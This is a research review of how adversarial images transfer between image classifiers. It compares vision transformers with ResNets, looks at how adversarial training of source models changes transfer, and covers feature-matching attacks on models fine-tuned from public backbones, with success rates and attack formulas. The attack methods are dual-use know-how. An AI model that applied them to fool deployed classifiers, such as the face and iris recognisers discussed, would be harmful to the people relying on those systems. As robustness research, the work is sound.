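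Mahmood and colleagues built one transfer matrix for each of three datasets. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 matrices cover eight models: three ViTs, a hybrid of a ViT and a ResNet-50, two BiT models and two ResNets. The ImageNet matrix covers seven: a ViT-B, a ViT-L in two input sizes, two BiT models and two ResNets. For each pair of models, the researchers took 1,000 images that both classified correctly, attacked them with FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM, and kept the highest of the three transfer rates. The perturbation limit was about 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 16/255 on ImageNet.

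On ImageNet, images made on ViT-L fooled ResNet-50 43.7% of the time, while images made on ResNet-50 fooled ViT-L 18.8% of the time. The gap reversed on CIFAR-100, where images made on ViT-L fooled ResNet-56 9.9% of the time and images made on ResNet-56 fooled ViT-L 15.3% of the time. Each pair was tested on 1,000 images, so chance is unlikely to explain either gap. In all eight pairings of a ResNet with a ViT or the hybrid, the ResNet was the more successful source on CIFAR-100 and the less successful source on CIFAR-10.

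The next table averages the rates by kind of network. It leaves out the hybrid and the ViT-L with the larger input.

| Source → target | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT → ResNet | 16% | 11% | 42% |
| ResNet → ViT | 7% | 20% | 23% |
| ViT → BiT | 50% | 52% | 34% |
| BiT → ViT | 11% | 25% | 9% |
| ResNet → BiT | 17% | 29% | 40% |
| BiT → ResNet | 8% | 5% | 18% |

BiT models are ResNets, so the last two rows compare convolutional networks with each other. Transfer in these rows is as lopsided as in the rows for ViTs and ResNets, and more lopsided on CIFAR-100. A large difference between the two directions therefore does not prove that attention and convolution behave differently.

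Testing the ResNets and ViTs against BiT helps to separate a strong source from an easy target. On ImageNet, images made on the ResNets fooled BiT slightly more often than images made on the ViTs (40% versus 34%), but BiT images fooled the ResNets twice as often as they fooled the ViTs. The ViTs' advantage on ImageNet therefore came from being hard to fool. On CIFAR-10, images made on the ViTs fooled BiT much more often than images made on the ResNets (50% versus 17%), and the ViTs were no harder to fool with BiT images than the ResNets were. BiT is an imperfect basis for comparison because it shares its basic design with the ResNets and its pretraining data with the ViTs.

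### Pretraining, input size and accuracy

The first complication is that the ViTs and BiT models were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of about 14 million images, and the ResNets were not. On CIFAR-10, adversarial images made on ViTs fooled the BiT models, which are also convolutional, about three times as often as they fooled the ResNets. If architecture decided the rate, the two kinds of convolutional network should have been about equally vulnerable.

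*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples Supplemental Material* reports another CIFAR-10 experiment, which varies the substitute model's pretraining but not its architecture. The attacker trains a small substitute, ViT-B with 32-pixel patches, on a tenth of the training images, labeled by querying the target, ViT-L. ViT-L correctly classified 53% of the MI-FGSM images when the substitute had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and 92.4% when it had not. Part of that difference may arise because a transformer trained on only 5,000 images is probably a poor classifier.

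The same experiments included a convolutional substitute, VGG-16, trained on all the images with labels from the target, ViT-L. Adversarial images made on VGG-16 reduced ViT-L's accuracy to 46.8%. By comparison, images made on the ordinary ResNets in the CIFAR-10 matrix fooled ViT-L only about 5% of the time. So images made on a convolutional network can fool a transformer fairly often, at least when the network has been trained to imitate it.

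Input size has an even clearer effect. The two ImageNet versions of ViT-L share an architecture and pretraining data, but one takes images 224 pixels wide and the other 512. Both cut the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so the 512-pixel version processes 1,024 patches instead of 196.

| Pair | ViT-L at 224 pixels | ViT-L at 512 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L → ViT-B | 90.9% | 28.0% |
| ViT-L → ResNet-50 | 43.7% | 28.4% |
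| ResNet-50 → ViT-L | 18.8% | 24.7% |
| ViT-L → ResNet-152 | 40.8% | 23.2% |
| ResNet-152 → ViT-L | 22.1% | 26.6% |

With the larger input, ViT-L's transfer rate to another transformer fell by more than two-thirds. Its lead over ResNet-50 shrank from 25 points to less than four, and it fell behind ResNet-152. The drop may come largely from resizing. Shrinking an image from 512 to 224 pixels per side blends about five pixels into one, which averages out much of a fine-grained perturbation. Even between the two versions of ViT-L, the transfer rate was 64.5% from the small-input version to the large-input one and 43.4% in the other direction.

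The models also differ in accuracy, especially on CIFAR-100, where the order flips. There the ViTs classify 92–94% of clean images correctly and the two ResNets 72–74%, while on CIFAR-10 the gap is only five or six points. Testing only on images that both models classify correctly removes ordinary errors but may create another bias. The ViT correctly classifies nearly every CIFAR-100 image that a ResNet does, so the test images are easy for the ResNet but typical for the ViT. This could make the ResNets look harder to fool than they are. It would explain why adversarial images made on ViTs fooled them less often on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, even though the ResNets were less accurate on CIFAR-100.

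### One-step attacks at several budgets

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) tested transfer using only FGSM, at several budgets up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25/255. The ImageNet models included three standard ViTs, several hybrids and various convolutional networks. Images made on the convolutional networks seldom fooled the ViTs, while images made on the ViTs caused higher error rates in other models. Transfer was also high within families, as earlier studies had found among convolutional networks. At large budgets, images made on ViTs were sometimes more effective than those made on convolutional networks.

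The size of this effect is hard to judge because the scores include errors the targets make without any attack. ViT-L misclassifies about 21% of clean images, and ShuffleNet, a small convolutional network for phones, about 31%. With small perturbations, such differences alone would make the convolutional targets look more vulnerable. They can't explain differences between sources, though, because every source is tested on the same targets.

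Shao and colleagues explain both effects by the patterns each network uses. They ran PGD directly on each model and kept only the coarse part of the perturbation, which varies slowly across the image, or only the fine part. As the budget rose from 0.001 to 0.01, the fine part cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 47.7% to 3.3%, but ViT-B's only from 66.3% to 33.4%. The coarse part lowered both by about 16 points. If convolutional networks rely heavily on fine detail, attacks on them will mostly alter fine detail, which matters less to a ViT. An attack on a ViT has to alter coarser patterns, which both kinds of network use.

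This explanation fits the ImageNet results, but the experiment tested white-box attacks, so it supports the explanation only indirectly. The explanation also does not account for the reversal on CIFAR-100.

The team checked whether pretraining made the ViTs robust to white-box attacks. Two convolutional networks pretrained on about 100 million and 940 million images were no more robust to these attacks than ordinary ResNets, which is evidence against pretraining as the cause. Pretraining could still affect transfer, because transfer depends on what two networks have in common.

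### Models with the same pretraining data

*The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains* avoids two of these complications because its six models were all trained on the 1,000-class ImageNet and take 224-pixel images. The models are one ViT, two ResNets and three that the paper calls hybrids: DeiT, which learns partly from a convolutional teacher; ConViT, whose attention can imitate local filters; and Swin, which restricts attention to windows of the image.

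The researchers adapted each model to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 by linear probing, which means they froze the pretrained network and trained only a new final layer. They kept only the images that all six models classified correctly, which left 7,308 from CIFAR-10, 4,542 from CIFAR-100 and 7,517 from STL-10. They then used each model to make an adversarial version of every image, using PGD with ten steps and a budget of 4/255. This produced 19,367 adversarial images per model across the three datasets, although the abstract gives that figure as the number for each task.

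On CIFAR-100, the paper's normalised scores for success as a source and vulnerability as a target were as follows.

| Kind of model | Success as source | Vulnerability as target |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| Hybrids (mean of three) | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| ResNets (mean of two) | 0.59 | 0.96 |

The ViT was the best source and the hardest target, the ResNets were the worst sources and the easiest targets, and the hybrids came in between. Mahmood and colleagues found the reverse on the same dataset, where ResNets fooled ViTs more often than ViTs fooled ResNets. The most obvious difference between the studies is how they prepared the ResNets. One trained them for CIFAR-100 without ImageNet-21K pretraining, while the other put a new final layer on a frozen ImageNet network. Architecture alone evidently doesn't determine which type of model fools the other more often.

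The pattern was strong on CIFAR-10, as on CIFAR-100, but faint on STL-10. STL-10's images come from ImageNet, so the frozen networks already suited them. All six models were right on about 94% of its test images, compared with 73% for CIFAR-10 and 45% for CIFAR-100. The ResNets' vulnerability on CIFAR may therefore partly reflect how badly their frozen features fit those images. The paper concludes that transformers should be the default choice against transfer attacks, but one ViT is limited evidence for that, and it was larger than the ResNets, with 87 million parameters against their 26 and 60 million.

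The paper also criticises earlier work, including that of Shao and colleagues and Mahmood and colleagues, for attacking whole test sets without allowing for errors the models make on unaltered images. The criticism is fair to Shao's group, but Mahmood's group used only images that both models in a pair classified correctly.

### Does low transfer reflect a weak attack?

All these studies used standard attacks, most of which researchers developed on convolutional networks. In *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) argue that images made on transformers transfer poorly only because the attacks use those models badly. They started by asking why MI-FGSM images made on DeiT-B, with 86 million parameters, fooled a ResNet-152 and a ViT-L less often than images made on DeiT-T, with five million, even though DeiT-B is the more capable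 model.

Naseer and colleagues' explanation concerns the class token, an extra vector that passes through the transformer with the image patches and collects information from them. Each block updates the token, and the final layer turns the last version into a prediction. A standard attack uses only that prediction. Their self-ensemble method feeds the class token from every block into the final layer, which turns one transformer into a set of classifiers, and attacks them all together. In DeiT models, the tokens from the first six blocks give almost no correct predictions because training never fitted them to the final layer. A second step, token refinement, adds small trained modules that make these early tokens more useful. With both steps, transfer from the DeiT models rose substantially.

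A different change to the attack supports the same conclusion. In *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) treated the attention weights as constants when calculating the gradient, so that the attack could not exploit how one particular transformer relates its patches. For I-FGSM on ViT-B, with ten steps and a budget of 16/255, this raised the average success rate on other models from 29.92% to 42.47%. They then added a method that alters a random selection of patches at each step. Compared with two existing attacks, the combination raised success rates by about a sixth against other transformers and by more than a quarter against ordinary convolutional networks.

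The two kinds of network can share weaknesses even when transfer between them is low. Mahmood and colleagues proposed a defense that randomly picks a ViT or a BiT model for each image, then designed an attack to defeat it. The attack combines both models' gradients and weights the ViT's by its attention map. According to the *Supplemental Material*, when the attack weighted the two models equally on CIFAR-10, its images fooled the BiT model 99.9% of the time and ViT-L only 5.1%. After tuning, which gave almost all the weight to ViT-L, the images fooled ViT-L 72.7% of the time and BiT 75.3%. This isn't transfer, because the attacker needs full access to both models. But it shows that perturbations within the usual size limit can fool both, and that attacks on one model alone mostly fail to find them.

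None of this makes transfer less lopsided. On ImageNet, images made on ViTs fooled ResNets more often than images made on ResNets fooled ViTs. If the ViT-to-ResNet rates are too low because the attacks make poor use of transformers, improving only those attacks would widen the gap. A fair comparison has to improve the attacks for both architectures.

### The gap under a strong attack

TA-Bench makes that comparison, at a budget of 8/255. Its combined attack, which adds momentum and several input augmentations, transferred more than five times as often as I-FGSM from both ViT-B and ResNet-50. ResNet-50's transfer rate was 2.5 points higher than ViT-B's with I-FGSM and three points lower with the combined attack. Naseer and colleagues were therefore right that a weak attack understates how well images made on transformers transfer, but it understates this almost as much for convolutional networks.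 The combined attack also raised transfer from ViT-B without using anything specific to transformers.

Li and colleagues also tested the self-ensemble. Adding it to I-FGSM on ViT-B raised the average transfer rate by only 0.1 percentage points. Adding it to the combined attack raised the rate for images made on DeiT-B from 63.4% to 81.4% but lowered the rate for images made on ViT-B from 67.3% to 64.1%.

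To compare the two architectures directly, Li and colleagues added a method that sends the gradient mainly through the shortcuts between layers, which both networks have. Convolutional targets kept 28–37% accuracy on adversarial images made on ViT-B, while transformer targets kept 37–48% on those made on ResNet-50. The table gives these results as transfer rates.

| Target | From ResNet-50 | From ViT-B |
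|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | – | 70.0% |
| VGG-19 | 97.3% | 71.7% |
| Inception v3 | 92.1% | 63.6% |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 70.6% | 62.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 71.5% | 66.3% |
| ViT-B | 51.7% | – |
| DeiT-B | 52.4% | 71.2% |
| BEiT-B | 63.2% | 84.4% |
| Swin-B | 52.3% | 76.7% |
| MLP-Mixer-B | 61.3% | 74.1% |

On average, ViT-B's images fooled the five convolutional networks 67% of the time, and ResNet-50's fooled the four transformers 55% of the time, leaving a gap of 12 points. Between ViT-B and ResNet-50 the gap is 18 points, close to the 20 that Mahmood and colleagues measured for the same two designs (44.0% and 23.8%). The gap is smaller relative to the rates, however, because the rate in the harder direction is more than twice what they measured, even though the budget was half as large.

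Differences in training can change transfer rates by about as much as the remaining gap. ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B share an architecture but differ in training, and ResNet-50's images fooled BEiT-B 11.5 points more often than they fooled ViT-B. A study with BEiT-B as its only transformer target would have found transfer from ResNet-50 only slightly less successful than transfer from ViT-B to convolutional networks.

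For an attacker, a source's similarity to the target matters more than its average transfer rate. ResNet-50 was the better source against all four convolutional networks on which the two can be compared, and ViT-B was better against all three transformers. ViT-B's small lead in the overall average depends on the mix of targets. ResNet-50 would have had a much higher average if the targets had been only the older convolutional networks that most early papers used.

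ViT-B kept its lead on a wider set of models. Li and colleagues tried the combined attack, without the shortcut method, on 15 further models not used to tune any attack. Eight were transformers and seven were convolutional, and many were large recent designs. ViT-B's images fooled them 57.9% of the time on average, and ResNet-50's 47.6%. On the original targets, doubling the budget to 16/255 raised the rates to 86.8% for ViT-B and 84.7% for ResNet-50, which are close enough to the maximum to leave little room for a difference.

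### Generative attacks

The gap is much wider when a trained generator produces the perturbation. The best such attack in TA-Bench, trained against a ResNet-152, fooled ResNet-50 92.8% of the time and ViT-B 14.2%. The combined attack on the same ResNet-152 fooled ViT-B 50.5% of the time.

*NAT*, whose generators disrupt single neurons in a VGG-16, shows a similar gap over more targets. With a perturbation limit of 10/255, one generator changed the prediction for an average of 84.0% of images across 16 convolutional networks and 25.0% across seven transformers. When an attack counted as successful if any of ten generators worked on an image, the rates were 93.9% and 44.9%, and with 40 generators they were 96.2% and 53.5%. These results confirm that transformers are hard targets for this method, but they can't show how lopsided transfer is because the paper includes no attack from transformers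 to convolutional networks.

Targeted attacks on transformers succeed far less often. *Everywhere Attack* (2025), which attacks many regions of the image at once, raised average success against three transformers from 0.6% to 1.0% in the least favourable setting and from 2.8% to 7.7% in the most favourable. Attacks succeeded more often against Visformer, which uses convolutions in its early layers, than against ViT-B or PiT-B, a transformer that shrinks its grid of patches in stages.

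### Hybrids, ConvNeXt and state-space models

Visformer's weakness fits the intermediate position of the hybrids on CIFAR-100, but Mahmood and colleagues' hybrid fits that pattern less well. On CIFAR-10, its images fooled the two ResNets 27–29% of the time, more often than those of any pure ViT, and fooled the pure ViTs 40–58% of the time. It was also nearly as hard to fool with ResNet or BiT images as the ViTs were. On CIFAR-100, however, images from ViT-B with 32-pixel patches fooled the ResNets more often than the hybrid's did.

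Papers also disagree about what a hybrid is. DeiT's only convolutional layer is the one that cuts the image into patches. *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains* still counts it as a hybrid because its teacher was a convolutional network, while *NAT* and TA-Bench count it as a transformer. Group averages from different papers therefore cover different kinds of model.

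ConvNeXt-B, the convolutional network with features borrowed from transformers, was almost as good a source as ViT-B under TA-Bench's combined attack. With a change to how the attack calculates gradients through ConvNeXt-B's activation functions, its average rate reached 81.2%, less than a percentage point below the best result in the benchmark. As a target it behaved more like a convolutional network. ResNet-50's images fooled it more often than they fooled any of the transformers, so a good source is evidently not always a hard target.

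*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (2025) introduces a new form of input augmentation. When the adversarial images were made on ViT-B, this method was not the strongest attack on ViT-B itself, but of the attacks compared it transferred best to every other ordinary classifier. This again suggests that the usual attacks fit a transformer source too closely.

State-space models, a newer alternative to attention, read image patches in sequence and carry information forward in a running summary. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) tests them as a separate group of targets, alongside convolutional networks, transformers and defended models. Its attack uses queries to a model to find natural-looking changes to an image, and it transferred to all four groups more reliably than other query-based attacks. But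 the paper measures these changes by how similar the images look rather than by a pixel budget, so its rates aren't comparable with those above. A fair comparison would require testing state-space models as both sources and targets, at a standard pixel budget and with the same pretraining data and input size as the other networks.

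## Does adversarial training raise or lower transfer?

Adversarial training makes a network much harder to fool with images made on ordinary networks. It can also make the network a better source of images that fool others, but this second effect depends on the strength of the training, the attack and the budget. The training method looks for network parameters θ that minimise the average, over the training images, of

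max J(x + δ, y; θ),  subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where δ is a perturbation and ε is the training budget. In practice, a short attack such as PGD finds a harmful δ for each image, and the training step then lowers the network's loss on the altered image. An attacker can later use a larger budget than the one the network trained with.

### Thirty-six networks trained both ways

Mohamed Awad and colleagues tested both effects in *Defense That Attacks*. They adversarially trained 36 ImageNet architectures with a perturbation budget of 2/255 and took standard versions of the same architectures from TensorFlow's public collection. They tested transfer from four small sources (DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny) to eight large targets (seven convolutional networks and ViT-Base), using both versions of each. They used each source to alter 2,000 validation photographs with a budget of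 16/255.

Awad and colleagues used momentum integrated gradients (MIG), a variant of MI-FGSM, because it transferred better than PGD between convolutional networks and transformers. At each step, MIG averages the gradient over 20 copies of the image, ranging from nearly black to full brightness, and multiplies the average by the pixel values.

The reported accuracies are raw, so the errors include images that the targets misclassify even without an attack. In the paper's appendix, clean accuracy averages 64.3% for the adversarially trained targets and 78.3% for the standard ones. The last column below uses these averages to estimate the share of correctly classified images that the attack turned into errors, assuming that images the target already misclassified stayed wrong.

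| Source → target | Target accuracy, clean | Target accuracy, attacked | Estimated transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained → adversarially trained | 64.3% | 13.16% | 80% |
| Adversarially trained → standard | 78.3% | 26.58% | 66% |
| Standard → standard | 78.3% | 32.88% | 58% |
| Standard → adversarially trained | 64.3% | 48.09% | 25% |

An accuracy of 13.16% is an error rate of about 87%, but the targets misclassified 36% of the photographs before any attack, so transfer did not cause around two-fifths of the errors. Images made on adversarially trained sources lowered the accuracy of both kinds of target by almost the same amount, 51 or 52 percentage points. The adversarially trained targets look more vulnerable to these images only when the drop is measured relative to their lower starting accuracy.

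The comparison between sources is more reliable because both kinds of source were tested on the same targets. Against adversarially trained targets, images made on the adversarially trained source transferred better in all 32 pairs, usually by a wide margin. Against standard targets, they transferred better in 27 of 32 pairs, but the average difference in target accuracy was only 6.3 points.

The full results also allow a split by architecture. The table gives the targets' accuracy under attack, so lower numbers mean more transfer.

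| Source → target | Pairs | Both adversarially trained | Only source | Neither | Only target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN → CNN | 21 | 9.0% | 22.2% | 27.3% | 46.7% |
| CNN → ViT | 3 | 19.3% | 34.7% | 52.4% | 54.9% |
| ViT → CNN | 7 | 23.8% | 34.3% | 41.1% | 49.4% |
| ViT → ViT | 1 | 6.9% | 39.5% | 33.9% | 48.3% |

The paper's text gives 11.95% for transfer between two adversarially trained ViTs, but its full table gives 6.90%. Against standard targets, adversarially training the source raised transfer most from convolutional networks to the ViT, by almost 18 points, and lowered it in the only ViT-to-ViT pair. The standard source did better in five pairs, three of which were between models from the same family (DenseNets, EfficientNets and ViTs). An attacker who knows the target's family may therefore do better with a standard-trained model from that family.

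Awad and colleagues attribute the results to the features the networks learn. On a photograph of an ostrich, the adversarially trained DenseNet-121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard version relied more on feather texture and background. Perturbing features that many networks use should fool more of them. A few such pictures aren't enough to establish this explanation.

The experiment could exaggerate transfer between adversarially trained networks for two reasons. First, the attack budget was eight times the training budget. Even with a budget of 5/255, white-box PGD cut these eight targets to 6–13% accuracy. Second, the adversarially trained convolutional networks shared one training recipe, including the optimiser. The choice of optimiser alone can change transfer rates considerably. The standard versions were obtained pretrained, so adversarial training was probably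 not the only difference between the two groups.

### Slightly robust sources

A very small amount of adversarial training can be enough to raise transfer. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) compared a standard ResNet-50 with nine adversarially trained ones, with l2 training budgets from 0.01 to 5. They focused on targeted attacks. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs from different classes, they picked a wrong label at random and ran 300 steps of an attack with momentum and input augmentation, using a budget of 16/255.

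The table shows how often each target gave the chosen label when the attack maximised that label's score directly.

| Target | Standard source | Training budget 0.1 | Training budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50 V2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| Inception v3 | 43.6% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 39.6% | 68.9% | 53.6% |
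| Mean of eight convolutional targets | 43.2% | 72.6% | 57.4% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions. The version used here is a transformer that classifies a photograph by choosing the label text that fits it best. Errors that a target model makes on unaltered images hardly affect these rates, because it seldom gives one particular wrong label by accident.

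A training budget of about 0.1 worked best against convolutional targets. That is less than a tenth of one step on the 0–255 scale per colour value when spread evenly over a photograph 224 pixels wide. The two transformers in the table were easier to fool with the more robust source. The best budget also depends on the attack. When Springer and colleagues used the ordinary cross-entropy loss instead, the mean transfer rate to convolutional targets was 12.8% from the standard source, 53.5% from a source trained with a budget of 0.1, and 61.2% from one trained with a budget of 1.

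With still more adversarial training, transfer to standard targets declined. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* suggests that a very robust source does not use many of the fine patterns that ordinary networks rely on, so an attack on it does not alter them. To test this, the paper altered images until the source's last hidden layer responded to them much as it did to a different photograph, then measured how similar the target network's responses to the two images were. Similarity peaked at source training budgets between 0.1 and 0.5 for convolutional targets, and between 0.5 and 1 for most transformers. At a budget of 5, seven of the eight convolutional targets showed no more similarity than with the standard source.

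This pattern may explain why the adversarially trained sources in *Defense That Attacks* had only a small advantage against standard convolutional targets. Their training budget of 2/255 per colour value allows an l2 change of about 3, well above the best range for such targets. The larger gain against the standard ViT is also consistent with this pattern, since the best sources for attacking transformers were more robust than those for convolutional targets. However, a per-value budget is not equivalent to an l2 budget, and Springer and colleagues had only one ResNet-50 at each training budget. They also found a smaller benefit from slight robustness on CIFAR-10.

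### When the advantage disappears

A stronger attack can remove most of the benefit. Li and colleagues included an adversarially trained ResNet-50, from Springer and colleagues' published code, in TA-Bench. At a budget of 8/255, images made on this model left the nine main targets at 47.49% accuracy under plain I-FGSM and 43.00% under the stronger combined attack. The model was a far better source than the standard ResNet-50 under I-FGSM but a worse one under the combined attack. The next table compares the two sources' transfer rates and adds three more tests.

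| Targets and budget | Attack | Standard source | Adversarially trained source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine main targets, 8/255 | I-FGSM | 12.2% | 52.5% |
| | Combined | 64.3% | 57.0% |
| 15 further targets, 8/255 | I-FGSM | 10.1% | 36.1% |
| | Combined | 47.6% | 37.9% |
| Nine main targets, 16/255 | I-FGSM | 23.0% | 84.8% |
| | Combined | 84.7% | 90.3% |
| Three adversarially trained targets, 8/255 | I-FGSM | 4.4% | 8.2% |
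| | Combined | 5.8% | 13.6% |

At 8/255, the combined attack added 52 points to the standard source's transfer rate on the main targets, but less than five to the adversarially trained source's. Adversarial training and input augmentation seem to provide much of the same benefit, perhaps because both discourage perturbations that are specific to one network. Springer and colleagues found a similar pattern. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.1 quadrupled the mean targeted rate under the weaker loss but nearly doubled it under the stronger one.

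The advantage returned at the larger budget of 16/255, but it was under six points with the combined attack. Awad and colleagues used this budget and an attack without random input augmentation, both of which favour the adversarially trained source.

At smaller budgets, adversarial images made on a standard model can transfer much better than those made on an adversarially trained one. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine attacks on 181 models, with budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Their defended models came from RobustBench, a public collection of models built to resist attacks, mainly through adversarial training. They ranked these by white-box robustness and used the least robust, the median and the most robust as sources. The figures below are the percentage points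 that the attacks added to the targets' clean error, averaged over all nine.

| Source | CIFAR-10, standard targets | CIFAR-10, defended targets | ImageNet, standard targets | ImageNet, defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.4 | 2.5 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| Least robust defended | 14.7 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Median defended | 20.9 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 4.2 |
| Most robust defended | 22.2 | 8.3 | 7.8 | 4.4 |

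Standard sources were at least three times as effective as defended ones against standard targets, the reverse of what Awad and colleagues found. The smaller budget probably explains part of the disagreement, since an attack on a robust source may need larger changes to have much effect. The defended sources were also generally trained for more robustness than the slight amount that worked best for Springer and colleagues. And the standard CIFAR-10 sources and targets came from a single code repository, which may have raised transfer between them.

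One attack in this study, LGV, also worked well from defended sources. It continues training the source at a high learning rate, then attacks the resulting versions. With the median defended source, LGV added 85.9 points of error to standard CIFAR-10 targets, while no other attack added more than 24. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that the extra training undoes the source's robustness.

Adversarial training makes a model a better source of adversarial images against standard targets when the training is slight or the perturbation budget is large, and the gain is greatest with simple attacks. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that adversarial training improves transfer to these targets.

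### Adversarially trained targets

Results for adversarially trained targets are more consistent. In all these studies, images made on standard models rarely fool them, and images made on adversarially trained models do so more often. Springer and colleagues found that targeted images made on a standard ResNet-50 didn't transfer to five targets adversarially trained with an l2 budget of 3, even though the attack used a larger budget. Success rose substantially as the source model became more robust.

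The absolute rates are usually low, however. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026; not the Wang team cited earlier) used 500 ImageNet photographs that every model classified correctly. With PGD and a budget of 4/255, images made on a standard ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time, despite the shared architecture. The reverse rate was 5.6%. Among four adversarially trained models of different architectures, the average transfer rate was 5.8%. White-box attacks, which have direct access to the target model, fooled the same four models 14–42% of the time, so transfer succeeded about a fifth as often.

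A similar pattern appeared in a system that answers questions about images. Adversarial images made with the standard CLIP encoder, the part that processes the picture, caused errors at most 0.6% of the time when the system used an adversarially trained encoder instead. Images made with one adversarially trained encoder caused errors 6–12% of the time when the system used a different one, close to the white-box rates of 13–14%, where the images were made and tested on the same encoder.

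Wang and colleagues argue that untargeted tests at 16/255, the setting Awad and colleagues used, can overstate transfer because changes that large may damage the image for any classifier. In their own test with the same perturbation limit, PGD images made on an adversarially trained Swin-B fooled four standard models 78.5% of the time, but those made on a standard ResNet-50 fooled the other three only 6.2% of the time, so perturbation size alone can't explain the high rate. The Swin-B images may still have lost some of the visible content that people use to recognise the object. Asking people to label them would test this.

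Testing a defended model only with attacks made on standard models underestimates the risk. In Fenaux and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the best attack from a standard source raised the error of defended targets by 4.6 percentage points, while the best from a defended source raised it by 17.2. That is still far below the 92 points that the best attack added to standard targets.

Adversarial images made on more robust sources did not reliably transfer better to these targets. Fenaux and colleagues tested ten defended CIFAR-10 sources across the whole range of robustness and found correlations between robustness and transfer of −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

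The best source depends on whether the target is defended, so hiding this from the attacker should help the defender. Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to estimate that, if the attacker can choose any of the nine attacks, secrecy lowers the expected error rate by 0.18 percentage points on ImageNet and makes no difference on CIFAR-10.

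## How exposed are models fine-tuned from a public pretrained network?

Keeping a model secret hides less of it when it was fine-tuned from a public one. Many image classifiers begin as one of a few pretrained networks that anyone can download. The developer replaces the network's last layer with one for the new labels, keeps the rest, called the backbone, and trains the result on a much smaller set of images. An attacker who downloads the same backbone has most of the target's weights, or close approximations, without knowing its last layer, labels or training data.

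How closely the public network approximates the fine-tuned model depends on how the developer trains it. Freezing the backbone and training only a new last layer takes the least compute, while full fine-tuning, which retrains every layer, takes the most. Adapters fall in between, since they leave the original weights fixed and train small added modules. Attacks made using only the backbone often cause errors on more than 90% of images when the backbone stays frozen, and the strongest attacks also do so after full fine-tuning.

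### Attacking features instead of labels

Most of the attacks described so far raise the loss for the true label, so they need an output layer that includes that label. A backbone may have no such layer. It turns an image x into a list of numbers, the feature vector f(x), which the target's final layers use to choose a label. The attacker can try to change that vector instead.

Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, describe a simple version. The attacker computes f(x) for the clean image, adds random noise within the perturbation budget to get x′, and then runs the usual PGD loop to increase

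L = 1 − cos( f(x), f(x′) )

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two feature vectors. The random start is necessary because the cosine is at its maximum on the clean image, so the gradient there is zero. After enough steps, the target's final layers receive features that point in a different direction from the original ones, and they usually choose another label. *Headless Horseman*, a 2020 paper on attacks of this kind, reports that an attack that used no information about the target's labels lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 by over 40%.

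A targeted attack needs one example image of the class the attacker wants. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, alter the original image until its features at some layer K resemble those of the example image xₜ:

minimise ‖ f_K(x′) − f_K(xₜ) ‖₂,  subject to d(x′, x) < P

Here d measures the visible change and P limits it. (This Wang team did not write either 2026 paper cited earlier.) If the developer froze every layer up to K and the two sets of features matched exactly, the remaining layers would receive the same input as for xₜ and would give the same label, whatever they had learned. With a limited perturbation, the match is only approximate. For untargeted attacks, the team tried five example images from different classes and kept the closest match.

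### Frozen layers

Wang and colleagues tested this attack on four tasks, using the fine-tuning method that gave the best accuracy on each. They started from images that the target classified correctly and measured each rate over 1,000 attempts.

| Task | Backbone | Frozen layers | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces of 65 people | VGG-Face | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises of 1,000 people | VGG-16 | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
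| 43 traffic signs | VGG-16 | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| 102 kinds of flower | ResNet-50 | None | 1.1% | 37.25% |

VGG-Face is a VGG-16 trained to recognise faces, while the other backbones were trained on ImageNet. The untargeted iris result is weak evidence about shared weights, because the iris model was so sensitive to noise that the attack worked nearly every time, whichever layer it imitated.

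Attacks succeed less often as developers retrain more layers, but the tasks, architectures and perturbation limits also differ between rows of the table. For the flower images, the team also tested a VGG-16 with only its last layer retrained on the same 102 classes. With the same perturbation limit, the attack succeeded 99.4% of the time. The much lower flower rates in the table could therefore be due to retraining more layers, the different architecture, or both.

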